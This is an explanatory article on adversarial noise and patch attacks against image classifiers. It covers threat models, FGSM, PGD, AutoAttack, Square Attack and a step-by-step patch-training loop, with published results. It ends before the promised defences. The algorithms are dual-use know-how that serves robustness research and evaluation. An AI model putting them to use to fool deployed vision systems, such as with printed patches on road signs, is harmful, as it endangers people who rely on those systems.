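# Noise and patch attacks on image classifiers, and three defences: adversarial training, gradient masking and data normalisation

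## What the attacker may change, and how a defence is scored

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" or "stop sign". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled pictures. An attacker can often alter a picture so that the network mislabels it, even though a person would still recognise what it shows. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. One kind of alteration, adversarial noise, is a small change spread over all the pixels and computed to cause an error, usually too faint to notice. Another, the adversarial patch, is a small region of the image, or a printed sticker, that the attacker may fill with any pattern.

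Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the network's training data. Gradient masking makes the network's gradients, the slope information that most attacks follow, useless for finding adversarial examples, although such examples still exist. Data normalisation rescales the pixel values before the network's first layer, or the numbers that pass between its layers. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) counts adversarial training among the few mitigations that have proved resilient, alongside two families of methods that yield proofs of robustness. NIST also describes how attackers bypassed several defences that relied on masked gradients, and it does not list normalisation as a mitigation.

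### Images, scores and gradients

A digital image is an array of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and programmers rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. One step on the original scale then becomes 1/255, so limits on an attacker are written as fractions such as 8/255.

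The classifier is a function f that takes this array, x, and returns one score for each class. The label it predicts is the class with the highest score. The loss measures how badly the scores fit the correct label, y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The loss on an image is about 0.1 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gives a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss.

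An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels gives the direction in which to change them. It is a list of 150,528 slopes, one for each value in the image. If the slope at one value is 0.2, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by only about 0.002. But the attacker can change every value at once, each in the direction that raises the loss, and the small effects add up. The software that trains the network can already compute all these slopes in one pass.

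*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) sets out two common ways to pose the attacker's problem. The attacker can fix a limit on the change and look for the highest loss within it, or look for the smallest change that flips the label. The fast gradient sign method (one step along the sign of the gradient) and projected gradient descent (many small steps) both work within a fixed limit.

### The threat model

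In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask that every defence come with a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, the claim that the defence works is either impossible to disprove by experiment or trivial to disprove, because an attacker with no limits can swap the photograph of a dog for a photograph of a cat. The threat model also determines which attacks can refute the claim. If a defence is said to withstand changes up to a certain size, a larger change that fools it is worth knowing about but does not refute the claim.

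An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular label, which is harder because every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but not the reverse. The distinction matters when only some errors do damage. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where labelling a malicious program as benign is a disaster, but labelling a benign program as malicious may not matter to anyone.

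The attacker must also decide whether the change has to work on one image or on many. *The Attack Generator* (2019) calls this choice scope and treats it as a separate dimension of the threat model. A change computed for one image can exploit everything about that image, but the attacker needs the image first. A sticker on a road sign has to work on photographs that nobody has taken yet. Noise can be universal too. NIST cites work by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who constructed small perturbations that each cause errors when added to most images, and found that these carry over between network architectures.

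Attackers also differ in what they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows all of it, including the architecture, the weights and the defence. A black-box attacker knows none of this and can at most submit images and read the answers. Some services return the scores, from which an attacker can estimate the gradient; others return only the final label. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker who cannot see the answers can still use a transfer attack, computing an adversarial example on a substitute model and using it against the real one. In the transfer-only setting of *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), the attacker optimises the change on the substitute alone, without adjusting it for the target. NIST uses "gray-box" for everything between white-box and black-box, such as an attacker who knows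 the architecture but not the weights.

Carlini and colleagues argue that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883 under which the method may be public and only a small key stays secret. A defence may keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it through queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image meet both conditions. A single fixed random vector added to the network's output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the output they expect from the output they observe. The strict assumption is also practical, because robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the other way round.

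An attacker who knows every weight of the network may still run a weak attack. For example, a standard attack on its default settings may fail because the defence happens to disrupt one of its steps. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the particular defence, works out why the standard attack fails and redesigns it accordingly. NIST includes adaptive attacks in its definition of a white-box attack. It is safer to keep the terms separate, because a paper can report a "white-box evaluation" in which nobody tried to adapt the attack to the defence. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility".

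### Two budgets that do not overlap much

For noise, the limit is nearly always on a norm, a single number that measures the size of the change. If δ is the list of changes to the image's values, its L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any one value, and its L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attacker may choose any δ whose norm is at most epsilon, the perturbation budget. Researchers try to set epsilon low enough that no permitted change alters what the image shows.

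Most of the numbers come from two datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 classes. ImageNet has 1.3 million training and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes, and testers commonly resize and crop the images to 224 by 224 pixels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses the customary budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity on ImageNet.

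For a patch, the limit is on area. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), which presents a defence against patches, describes the patch by a mask r, an array with 0 at the pixels the attacker controls and 1 everywhere else. The attacked image is r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x′, where x is the original image, x′ is any image, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The attacker's pixels therefore completely replace the original ones inside the patch and leave the rest of the image unchanged. The attacker also chooses where the patch goes. A common test allows one square that covers 2% of the pixels, which is roughly 32 by 32 on a 224 by 224 image.

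The table puts both kinds of change on the same scale, for a 224 by 224 colour image.

| Change | Values changed | L-infinity norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 4/255 on every value | 150,528 | 0.016 | 6.1 |
| Noise of 8/255 on every value | 150,528 | 0.031 | 12.2 |
| Patch on 2% of pixels, each value moved by 0.5 | about 3,010 | 0.5 | 27.4 |
| Patch on 2% of pixels, each value moved by 1 | about 3,010 | 1 | 54.9 |

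When n values all change by the same amount, the L2 norm of the change is that amount times the square root of n. This gives 8/255 × √150,528 ≈ 12.2 for the noise and 0.5 × √3,010 ≈ 27.4 for the patch. The patch changes only a fiftieth of the values, but its change is 16 times the 8/255 noise attacker's maximum in L-infinity and more than twice the maximum in L2. A fainter patch that moved each value by 0.2 would have an L2 norm below 12.2, but each change would still be more than six times the noise attacker's limit for a single value. Noise also breaks the patch attacker's rule, because it alters the 98% of pixels that a patch must leave alone. A proof that covers every image within one budget therefore does not by itself cover the other.

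Experiments suggest that a defence against one kind of attack cannot be relied on to work against others. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), training against an attack that warps the image elastically gave little protection against other kinds of change and sometimes made the network more vulnerable to them. Patch attacks are especially hard to cover. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proposes a broader threat model, intended to match human perception, that nearly contains the norm-bounded attacks. It still excludes patch attacks, because a patch can be plainly visible without changing what the picture is of.

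*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) mainly argues that 8/255, a customary noise budget, is unrealistically strong, because simple detectors caught nearly all the images that AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of attacks, had altered at that budget. The same experiments suggested that gradient-based attacks become easier to detect as resolution rises, so results on CIFAR-10's tiny images may be a poor guide to larger ones. Defenders also rarely know the attacker's epsilon, so *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) also tests attacks at budgets other than the one the model assumes.

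Real attackers may ignore norms. NIST reports a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded noise is a highly limited model of real threats, but they defend it as precise and add that a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic models too. That prediction seems right where the attacker can upload a file. It is less convincing where the attacker can only change what is in front of a camera, because such an attacker can easily attach a sticker but cannot easily shift every value the camera records by a chosen amount. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025)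 repeatedly list patches and stickers among physical attacks, and they warn that no single mechanism covers all adversarial threats.

### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. It belongs in any report on a defence because many defences lower it. Carlini and colleagues note that any drop in clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are rare and an error under attack does little harm.

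In principle, robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can check every change, and Croce and colleagues point out that for norm budgets the exact calculation is NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently), even for networks with a single layer. Random sampling is no substitute because it can miss rare failures that an attacker would search for deliberately. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

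Testers therefore attack each image and count those the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists within the budget. A failed attack may mean that none exists, or that the attack was too weak to find one. The count can include images that a stronger attack would cause the model to misclassify, so measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate of the true figure.

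Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly and one attack breaks 300 of them. Measured robust accuracy is then 60%. A second attack breaks only 200, but 40 of those had survived the first. An image counts as robust only if it survives every attack, so the estimate drops to 56%. For a fixed model, test set and budget, further attacks can only lower the estimate or leave it unchanged, because an image broken by one attack still counts as broken when others fail on it.

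Adding a stronger attack to the evaluation sometimes barely changes a defence's robust accuracy. The top entry on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in 2021 had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack at 8/255. One additional attack lowered the robust accuracy to 66.56%, a difference of two images in 10,000. For many published defences the drop was much larger, and NIST describes a history of defences that passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks.

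Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a proof shows that no attack within the budget can change the classifier's correct prediction. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and in general certified ≤ true robust ≤ measured robust ≤ clean accuracy. Xiang and colleagues reached 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, anywhere on the image, so their system's true robust accuracy against such patches lies between those two figures. Certified accuracy can be far below true robust accuracy because an image without a proof may still be safe. Croce and colleagues observe that certificates often underestimate robustness significantly, especially when the network was not trained with certification in mind.

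A certificate holds only for the stated budget, so a proof for one 2% patch does not extend to a larger one. It also requires the correct label, which the tester has for a test set but the operator does not have for a new photograph. The 62.1% is therefore a guarantee about particular test images, but only an estimate of how often the system will withstand attacks on others.

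## How adversarial noise is computed

Random noise rarely fools a classifier, even when every pixel changes by the full amount the budget allows. To see why, suppose a simplified classifier computes one score by multiplying each of an image's d values by a weight of either +m or −m and adding the results. An attacker who knows the weights adds ε to each value with a positive weight and subtracts ε from each value with a negative one. Each change raises the score by εm, so together they raise it by εmd. If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, the changes mostly cancel, and the total change in the score has an average of zero and a standard deviation of εm√d.

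Computed noise therefore shifts the score √d times as much as typical random noise. The factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image. If m is 0.01 and ε is 8/255, computed noise shifts the CIFAR-10 score by 0.96, while random noise typically shifts it by about 0.02. The two kinds of noise have the same L-infinity and L2 norms and differ only in which values go up and which go down.

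In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy point out that random noise with an average of zero often leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it. They trained a network on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with random noise of ±ε added to every pixel. The network still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

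### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues use the same arithmetic to explain why adversarial examples exist. They argue that deep networks are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed extreme non-linearity. Designers build the networks from components that behave almost linearly, which makes them easy to train. If so, the loss keeps rising as the attacker moves along the gradient, and thousands of tiny changes add up as they do in the simplified classifier. The total shift grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

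This linear account explains why very simple classifiers are also vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a purely linear model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images altered with a budget of 0.25. The account also explains why an attacker can often succeed with a single gradient, and its proponents use it to explain why one adversarial example often fools networks with different architectures.

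*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. If the assumption were literally true, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. The paper reports that they lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. It concludes that the assumption is false. The result does rule out exact linearity, but the loss can keep rising across many regions if their slopes are similar. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, observed that for small budgets the loss is often linear enough for one step to find nearly the same examples as many steps. Linearity seems to be a useful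 approximation that gets worse as the budget grows.

A rival account attributes adversarial examples to patterns in the training data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call these patterns "non-robust features". They help to predict the correct label, but a small change can destroy or reverse them. People cannot recognise these patterns, but a network trained only to maximise accuracy benefits from using them. This account also gives a different explanation of why adversarial examples carry over between models. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), different networks learn the same fragile patterns because those patterns are reliably present in real images.

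The two accounts are partly compatible. The linear account explains how many small changes can have a large effect, and the feature account explains why training produces networks that respond to those changes. However, they suggest different remedies. If excess linearity is the main cause, a more non-linear architecture should help. If networks learn fragile patterns because these help them classify the training data, the training objective has to discourage their use. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a third cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap.

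### One step along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the linear calculation to a real network. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss at the original image x, with correct label y, and keeps only its signs:

x′ = clip(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)))

Here L is the loss and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixel values. The attack raises each pixel value by ε if the gradient for that value is positive and lowers it by ε if the gradient is negative. The clip operation then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so the result is still an image. The attack needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

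The sign of the gradient matters because the L-infinity budget limits each value separately. If the loss is linear, the attacker should change a value with a slope of 0.001 by the full amount allowed, just like one with a slope of 10. An L2 budget limits the combined change across all values, so the best linear step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε, and changes values with steeper slopes more. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the wrong label they want and subtracts the sign of its gradient, which makes that label more likely.

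### Many steps with projection

FGSM relies on slopes measured at the original image, which may no longer hold after a change of size ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and measures the slopes again after each one:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection that returns the image to the allowed set. Under an L-infinity budget, the attack runs as follows.

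1. Add an independent random number between −ε and ε to each value of the original image, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move each value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than ε from its original, set it to the nearest value within ε.
4. Clip every value to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
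6. Restart from a new random point if the first run fails, and count the attack as successful if any run finds a misclassified image.

*A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) writes steps 3 and 4 as a single projection onto the set of images that satisfy both limits. The random start lets the attacker explore different parts of that set. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many local maxima (points where no small move raises the loss), which were far apart but had similar losses. From this they conjectured that an attack using only gradients is unlikely to find much better maxima than PGD. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

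### A worked example with three pixels

Take a greyscale image with three pixels, x = (0.60, 0.95, 0.50), and a classifier with two classes. Let M be the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one, so that the classifier is right when M is positive:

M = x₁ − 2x₂ + 4|x₃ − 0.46| + 1.34

The absolute value puts a kink in the function, as common network layers do. For two classes, cross-entropy rises exactly when M falls, so the attacker reduces M by lowering pixel 1, raising pixel 2 and moving pixel 3 towards 0.46. The budget is 0.10 and the PGD step size is 0.04.

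| Stage | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| FGSM | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| PGD, random start | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| PGD, step 1 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| PGD, step 2 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| PGD, step 3 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.43 | −0.03 |
| PGD, step 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.47 | −0.12 |

FGSM fails because it moves pixel 3 by the full 0.10, past the kink at 0.46 and up the other side. PGD starts from a worse position but fools the classifier at its second step. In that step, pixel 2 would reach 1.01, but clipping brings it back to 1.00. In step 4, pixel 1 would drop to 0.47, 0.13 below its original value, so the projection returns it to 0.50.

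The example also shows that PGD can step over the best point. Pixel 3 now jumps between 0.47 and 0.43 and never reaches 0.46, where M would be −0.16. The attack still succeeds here, but if the constant in the formula were 1.48 instead of 1.34, M would be 0.02 at step 4 and −0.02 at the best point, so the attack would miss an adversarial example that exists within the budget.

### Choosing the steps and the loss

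An attack with too few steps makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues measured this on a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. The difference would not show on an undefended network, because even weak attacks usually break it.

Random restarts also strengthen the attack. On their MNIST network, trained in the same way, one 40-step run at a budget of 0.3 reduced accuracy to 93.2%. Raising the number of steps to 100 reduced it to 91.8%. Running the 40-step attack from 20 random starts reduced it to 90.4%, but took eight times as much computation as the single 100-step run. Combining 100 steps with 20 starts reduced it to 89.3%.

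The step size has to suit both the budget and the number of steps. With n steps of size α, a pixel value can change by at most nα. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, a total of 0.4. That is enough to move a value from its original to the limit of 0.3, but not from one end of the allowed range to the other. Steps that are too large overshoot, which may explain a result reported in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). When Kurakin and colleagues tested FGSM on ImageNet with budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, the error rate stayed between 63% and 69%.

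Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss usually stops rising after a few steps. A paper that reports 1,000 steps may therefore have used an attack hardly stronger than one with 50. Their version of PGD, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step size of 2ε and has set checkpoints, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size was not halved at the last checkpoint and the highest loss has not improved since. After each halving it continues from the image with the highest loss so far. In the three-pixel example, smaller steps would bring pixel 3 closer to 0.46.

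The choice of loss can matter more than the choice of steps. Cross-entropy can fail when the network is extremely confident. If the correct class leads every other class by 11 points in score, each of the others gets a probability of about 0.00002, which is small but still gives a usable gradient. Multiplying all the scores by 10 changes no label, but it raises the lead to 110, and the other probabilities become so small that the usual 32-bit numbers round them to zero. The gradient then becomes zero as well. A sign-based attack can use a small gradient because it discards the size, but a gradient of exactly zero gives it no direction.

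Croce and Hein found such a case in a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. The network's accuracy on the test images was 81.30% without an attack and 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy loss at a budget of 0.031. With a different loss, the same attack reduced accuracy to 41.16%.

Margin losses avoid the probabilities and compare the scores directly. If zᵢ is the score of class i, the margin loss for an untargeted attack is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class, z_y. It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built a family of attacks on this idea. Their L2 attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label t. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) writes its objective as

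minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′, t)

The term f is the lead of the strongest other class over t, or zero once t is ahead. While t is behind, the attack optimises both f and the size of the change. Once t leads, it only shrinks the change. The constant c sets the balance between f and the size of the change. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives a version with another parameter, κ, in which the attack continues until t leads by at least κ. Raising κ produces examples that the network misclassifies with more confidence, but it requires a larger change.

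Margin losses still depend on the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and call the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. If the scores are 9, 7 and 4 and the first class is correct, the margin loss is −2 and the DLR loss is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying every score by 100 changes the margin loss to −200 but leaves the DLR loss at −0.4.

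Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the most reliable setting of ordinary PGD and 54.00% under APGD. Under APGD, the margin loss reduced it to 49.46% and the DLR loss to 48.53%. On individual networks, robust accuracy was up to 21 points higher with the margin loss than with the DLR loss, and never more than 5 points lower. For networks trained against L2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference.

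### What each part of AutoAttack adds

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack and fixed all the settings in advance, so that a tester has nothing to tune.

The first component is APGD with cross-entropy. The second is APGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, which tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. An untargeted attack can fail by moving towards one wrong class when it could have reached another. On one CIFAR-10 network, switching from the untargeted to the targeted form lowered robust accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%.

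The third component, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, using a linear approximation of the boundary between the correct class and a target class. It can succeed on images where APGD fails because APGD instead tries to maximise the loss within a fixed budget. The fourth, Square Attack, searches without gradients, using up to 5,000 queries per image.

The table shows the accuracy of five of the networks in their test under each attack. The papers that proposed the defences have Mądry, Pang, Chan and Xiao as first authors. The budgets are 8/255 for the first three rows, 0.031 for the fourth and 0.3 for MNIST.

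| Defended network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Chan, CIFAR-10 | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
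| Mądry, MNIST | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

A tester who ran only the cross-entropy attack would have measured nearly 90% robust accuracy on the Pang network, when the true figure was zero. FAB found no adversarial examples on the Xiao network, where Square Attack did better than any of the gradient attacks. Across all 49 networks without random components, the targeted DLR attack was the most reliable. It was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on some network.

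AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of the 49 networks, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. For defences that use randomness, Croce and Hein average the gradient over 20 runs of the network at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences but do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

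### Attacks without the model's gradients

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a substitute network for the same task and runs PGD on it. The resulting images are more likely to fool the real model if the substitute closely resembles it.

Mądry and colleagues tested several substitutes against their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Seven steps of PGD on the network itself reduced accuracy to 50.0%. When they ran the same attack on a separately trained copy with the same defence and transferred the images, accuracy was 64.2%. When the copy had ordinary training, accuracy was 86.0%. A defender who tests only with adversarial images computed on an ordinarily trained network could therefore greatly overestimate the defence.

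An attack that works well on the substitute may transfer less well than others. With direct access to the same network, PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss reduced its accuracy to 46.8%, close to the 45.8% of the best cross-entropy attack. When the attacks were transferred from the defended copy, accuracy was 78.7% with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 64.2% with cross-entropy. An attack that stops close to the substitute's decision boundary may not cross the target's, which lies in a slightly different place. Carlini and Wagner propose high-confidence examples for transfer tests, since these lie further beyond the boundary.

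An attacker who can query the real model for its scores can instead estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and observing how the scores change. Raising and lowering each value of a 224 by 224 colour image separately would take 301,056 queries for a single gradient. Practical attacks use fewer queries by changing many values at once.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not use the gradient. Its L-infinity attack first shifts each one-pixel-wide column of the image at random by +ε or −ε in every colour. It then picks a square at a random position and shifts the whole square by +ε or −ε in each colour. If the correct class's lead shrinks, the attacker keeps the new square; otherwise, the attacker restores the old pixels. On a 224 by 224 image, the squares start at 50 pixels a side and shrink to 3 over 10,000 queries.

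Changing the image in squares makes the search efficient because convolutional networks process an image through small square windows. A uniform square completely fills more of these windows than scattered pixels or a long rectangle of the same area. On ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with uniform squares, compared with 401 when it changed scattered pixels with independent signs.

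Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. It failed on 0.3% of the images that Inception v3 had classified correctly, and on none for ResNet-50 or VGG-16, two other convolutional networks. The average number of queries was 197 for Inception v3, 73 for ResNet-50 and 31 for VGG-16. The median for VGG-16 was 1, so the random stripes alone were enough for at least half the images. Random noise is therefore much more harmful when neighbouring pixels change together. The coin-toss calculation doesn't apply to stripes because it assumes that every value changes independently.

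Adversarial noise is harder to find when a service returns only the label. Most small changes to the image leave the label the same, so the attacker cannot tell which of two failed attempts came closer. Some attacks need only the label, however, so hiding the scores is not a sufficient defence.

### How far undefended models fall

Goodfellow and colleagues, Mądry and colleagues, and Andriushchenko and colleagues report results on networks with no defence. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) adds results for CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the best match. The version in the table uses a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into tiles and relates them to one another.

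| Undefended model | Images | Attack | Budget | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s | FGSM | 0.25 | 99% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | FGSM | 0.25 | 89.4% |
| Small convolutional network | MNIST | FGSM | 0.3 | 93.6% |
| Inception v3 | ImageNet | Square Attack | 0.05 | 99.7% of those first classified correctly |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Square Attack | 0.05 | 100% of those first classified correctly |
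| CLIP, vision transformer | Average of eight datasets | PGD, 100 steps | 4/255 | 100% |

The MNIST budgets are large because the digits are nearly black and white, and people can still read them after such a change. On photographs, much smaller budgets are enough. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3 misclassify ImageNet images by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, an invisible difference of 1/255. A classifier can also assign high confidence to its wrong labels. The maxout network's confidence in them averaged 97.6%, so rejecting uncertain predictions would have caught few of them.

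Before the attack, CLIP classified 61.4% of the images correctly on average, with individual datasets ranging from 23.9% to 94.0%. Afterwards it classified none correctly on any dataset. According to *AGC* (2026), PGD reduced the average accuracy of a version of CLIP built on a convolutional ResNet from 53.2% to 0.4%, again over eight datasets.

Researchers disagree about whether transformers resist adversarial noise better than convolutional networks. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes studies that favour transformers and a comparison under identical training that found similar robustness. The dispute matters little in practice to a defender with an ordinarily trained model, because the accuracy of both types can fall to nearly zero under attack.

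Larger models and more training data do help against changes made without using the model's gradients. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models on random perturbations, geometric masks, altered objects, image corruptions and changes of artistic style, with no limit on the size of the change. The most robust model, a large version of DINOv2, misclassified an average of 10.3% of the images it had classified correctly before they were changed. Across the models, this rate was about 13 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in model size, and about 3 points lower for each tenfold increase in training data. Most of the CLIP models tested were less robust than the amount of their training data would predict. CLIP's total failure under PGD at 4/255 suggests that robustness to visible changes made without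 gradients is a poor guide to robustness against adversarial noise.

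## How an adversarial patch is made

Most noise attacks need the image in advance. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) instead computed a single patch that makes a classifier output the attacker's chosen class in many different scenes. Anyone can print the patch and place it in front of a camera. Their method follows gradients, as PGD does, but averages each gradient over many images and changes only the pixels of the patch.

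### One patch for many scenes

Brown and colleagues define a patch operator A(p, x, l, t). It takes a patch p, an image x, a location l and a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. It applies t to the patch and pastes the result onto x at l, replacing the pixels underneath. The attacker then looks for the patch

p̂ = arg maxₚ E[log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

ŷ is the target class and P is the probability that the classifier assigns to it. E is the average over training images, locations in the image and transformations from a chosen range. The formula contains no epsilon because each value in the patch may lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

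The logarithm makes the search favour scenes where the patch still fails. Raising the target's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 in one scene adds 2.3 to the sum, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 in another adds only 0.7.

The attacker can't compute the average over every combination of image, location and transformation, so they estimate it from random samples. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced this technique, called expectation over transformation (EOT), which AutoAttack also uses. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) details a training loop for patches, outlined below.

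1. Fill the patch with random values.
2. Take a set of training images that do not belong to the target class, and draw a random location and rotation for the patch.
3. Paste the patch onto the images and run them through the classifier, or through several classifiers.
4. Compute the loss for the target class, and trace its gradient back through the paste and the rotation to the patch's own pixels.
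5. Add up the gradients from all the images and classifiers, and change the patch in the direction that makes the target class more likely.
6. Repeat from step 2 with new random draws.

If the patch will be printed, the attacker also clips its values to the range from 0 to 1. Step 4 works because rotating, resizing and pasting make each pixel of the pasted patch a weighted sum of the original patch's pixels, so the gradient can pass through these operations.

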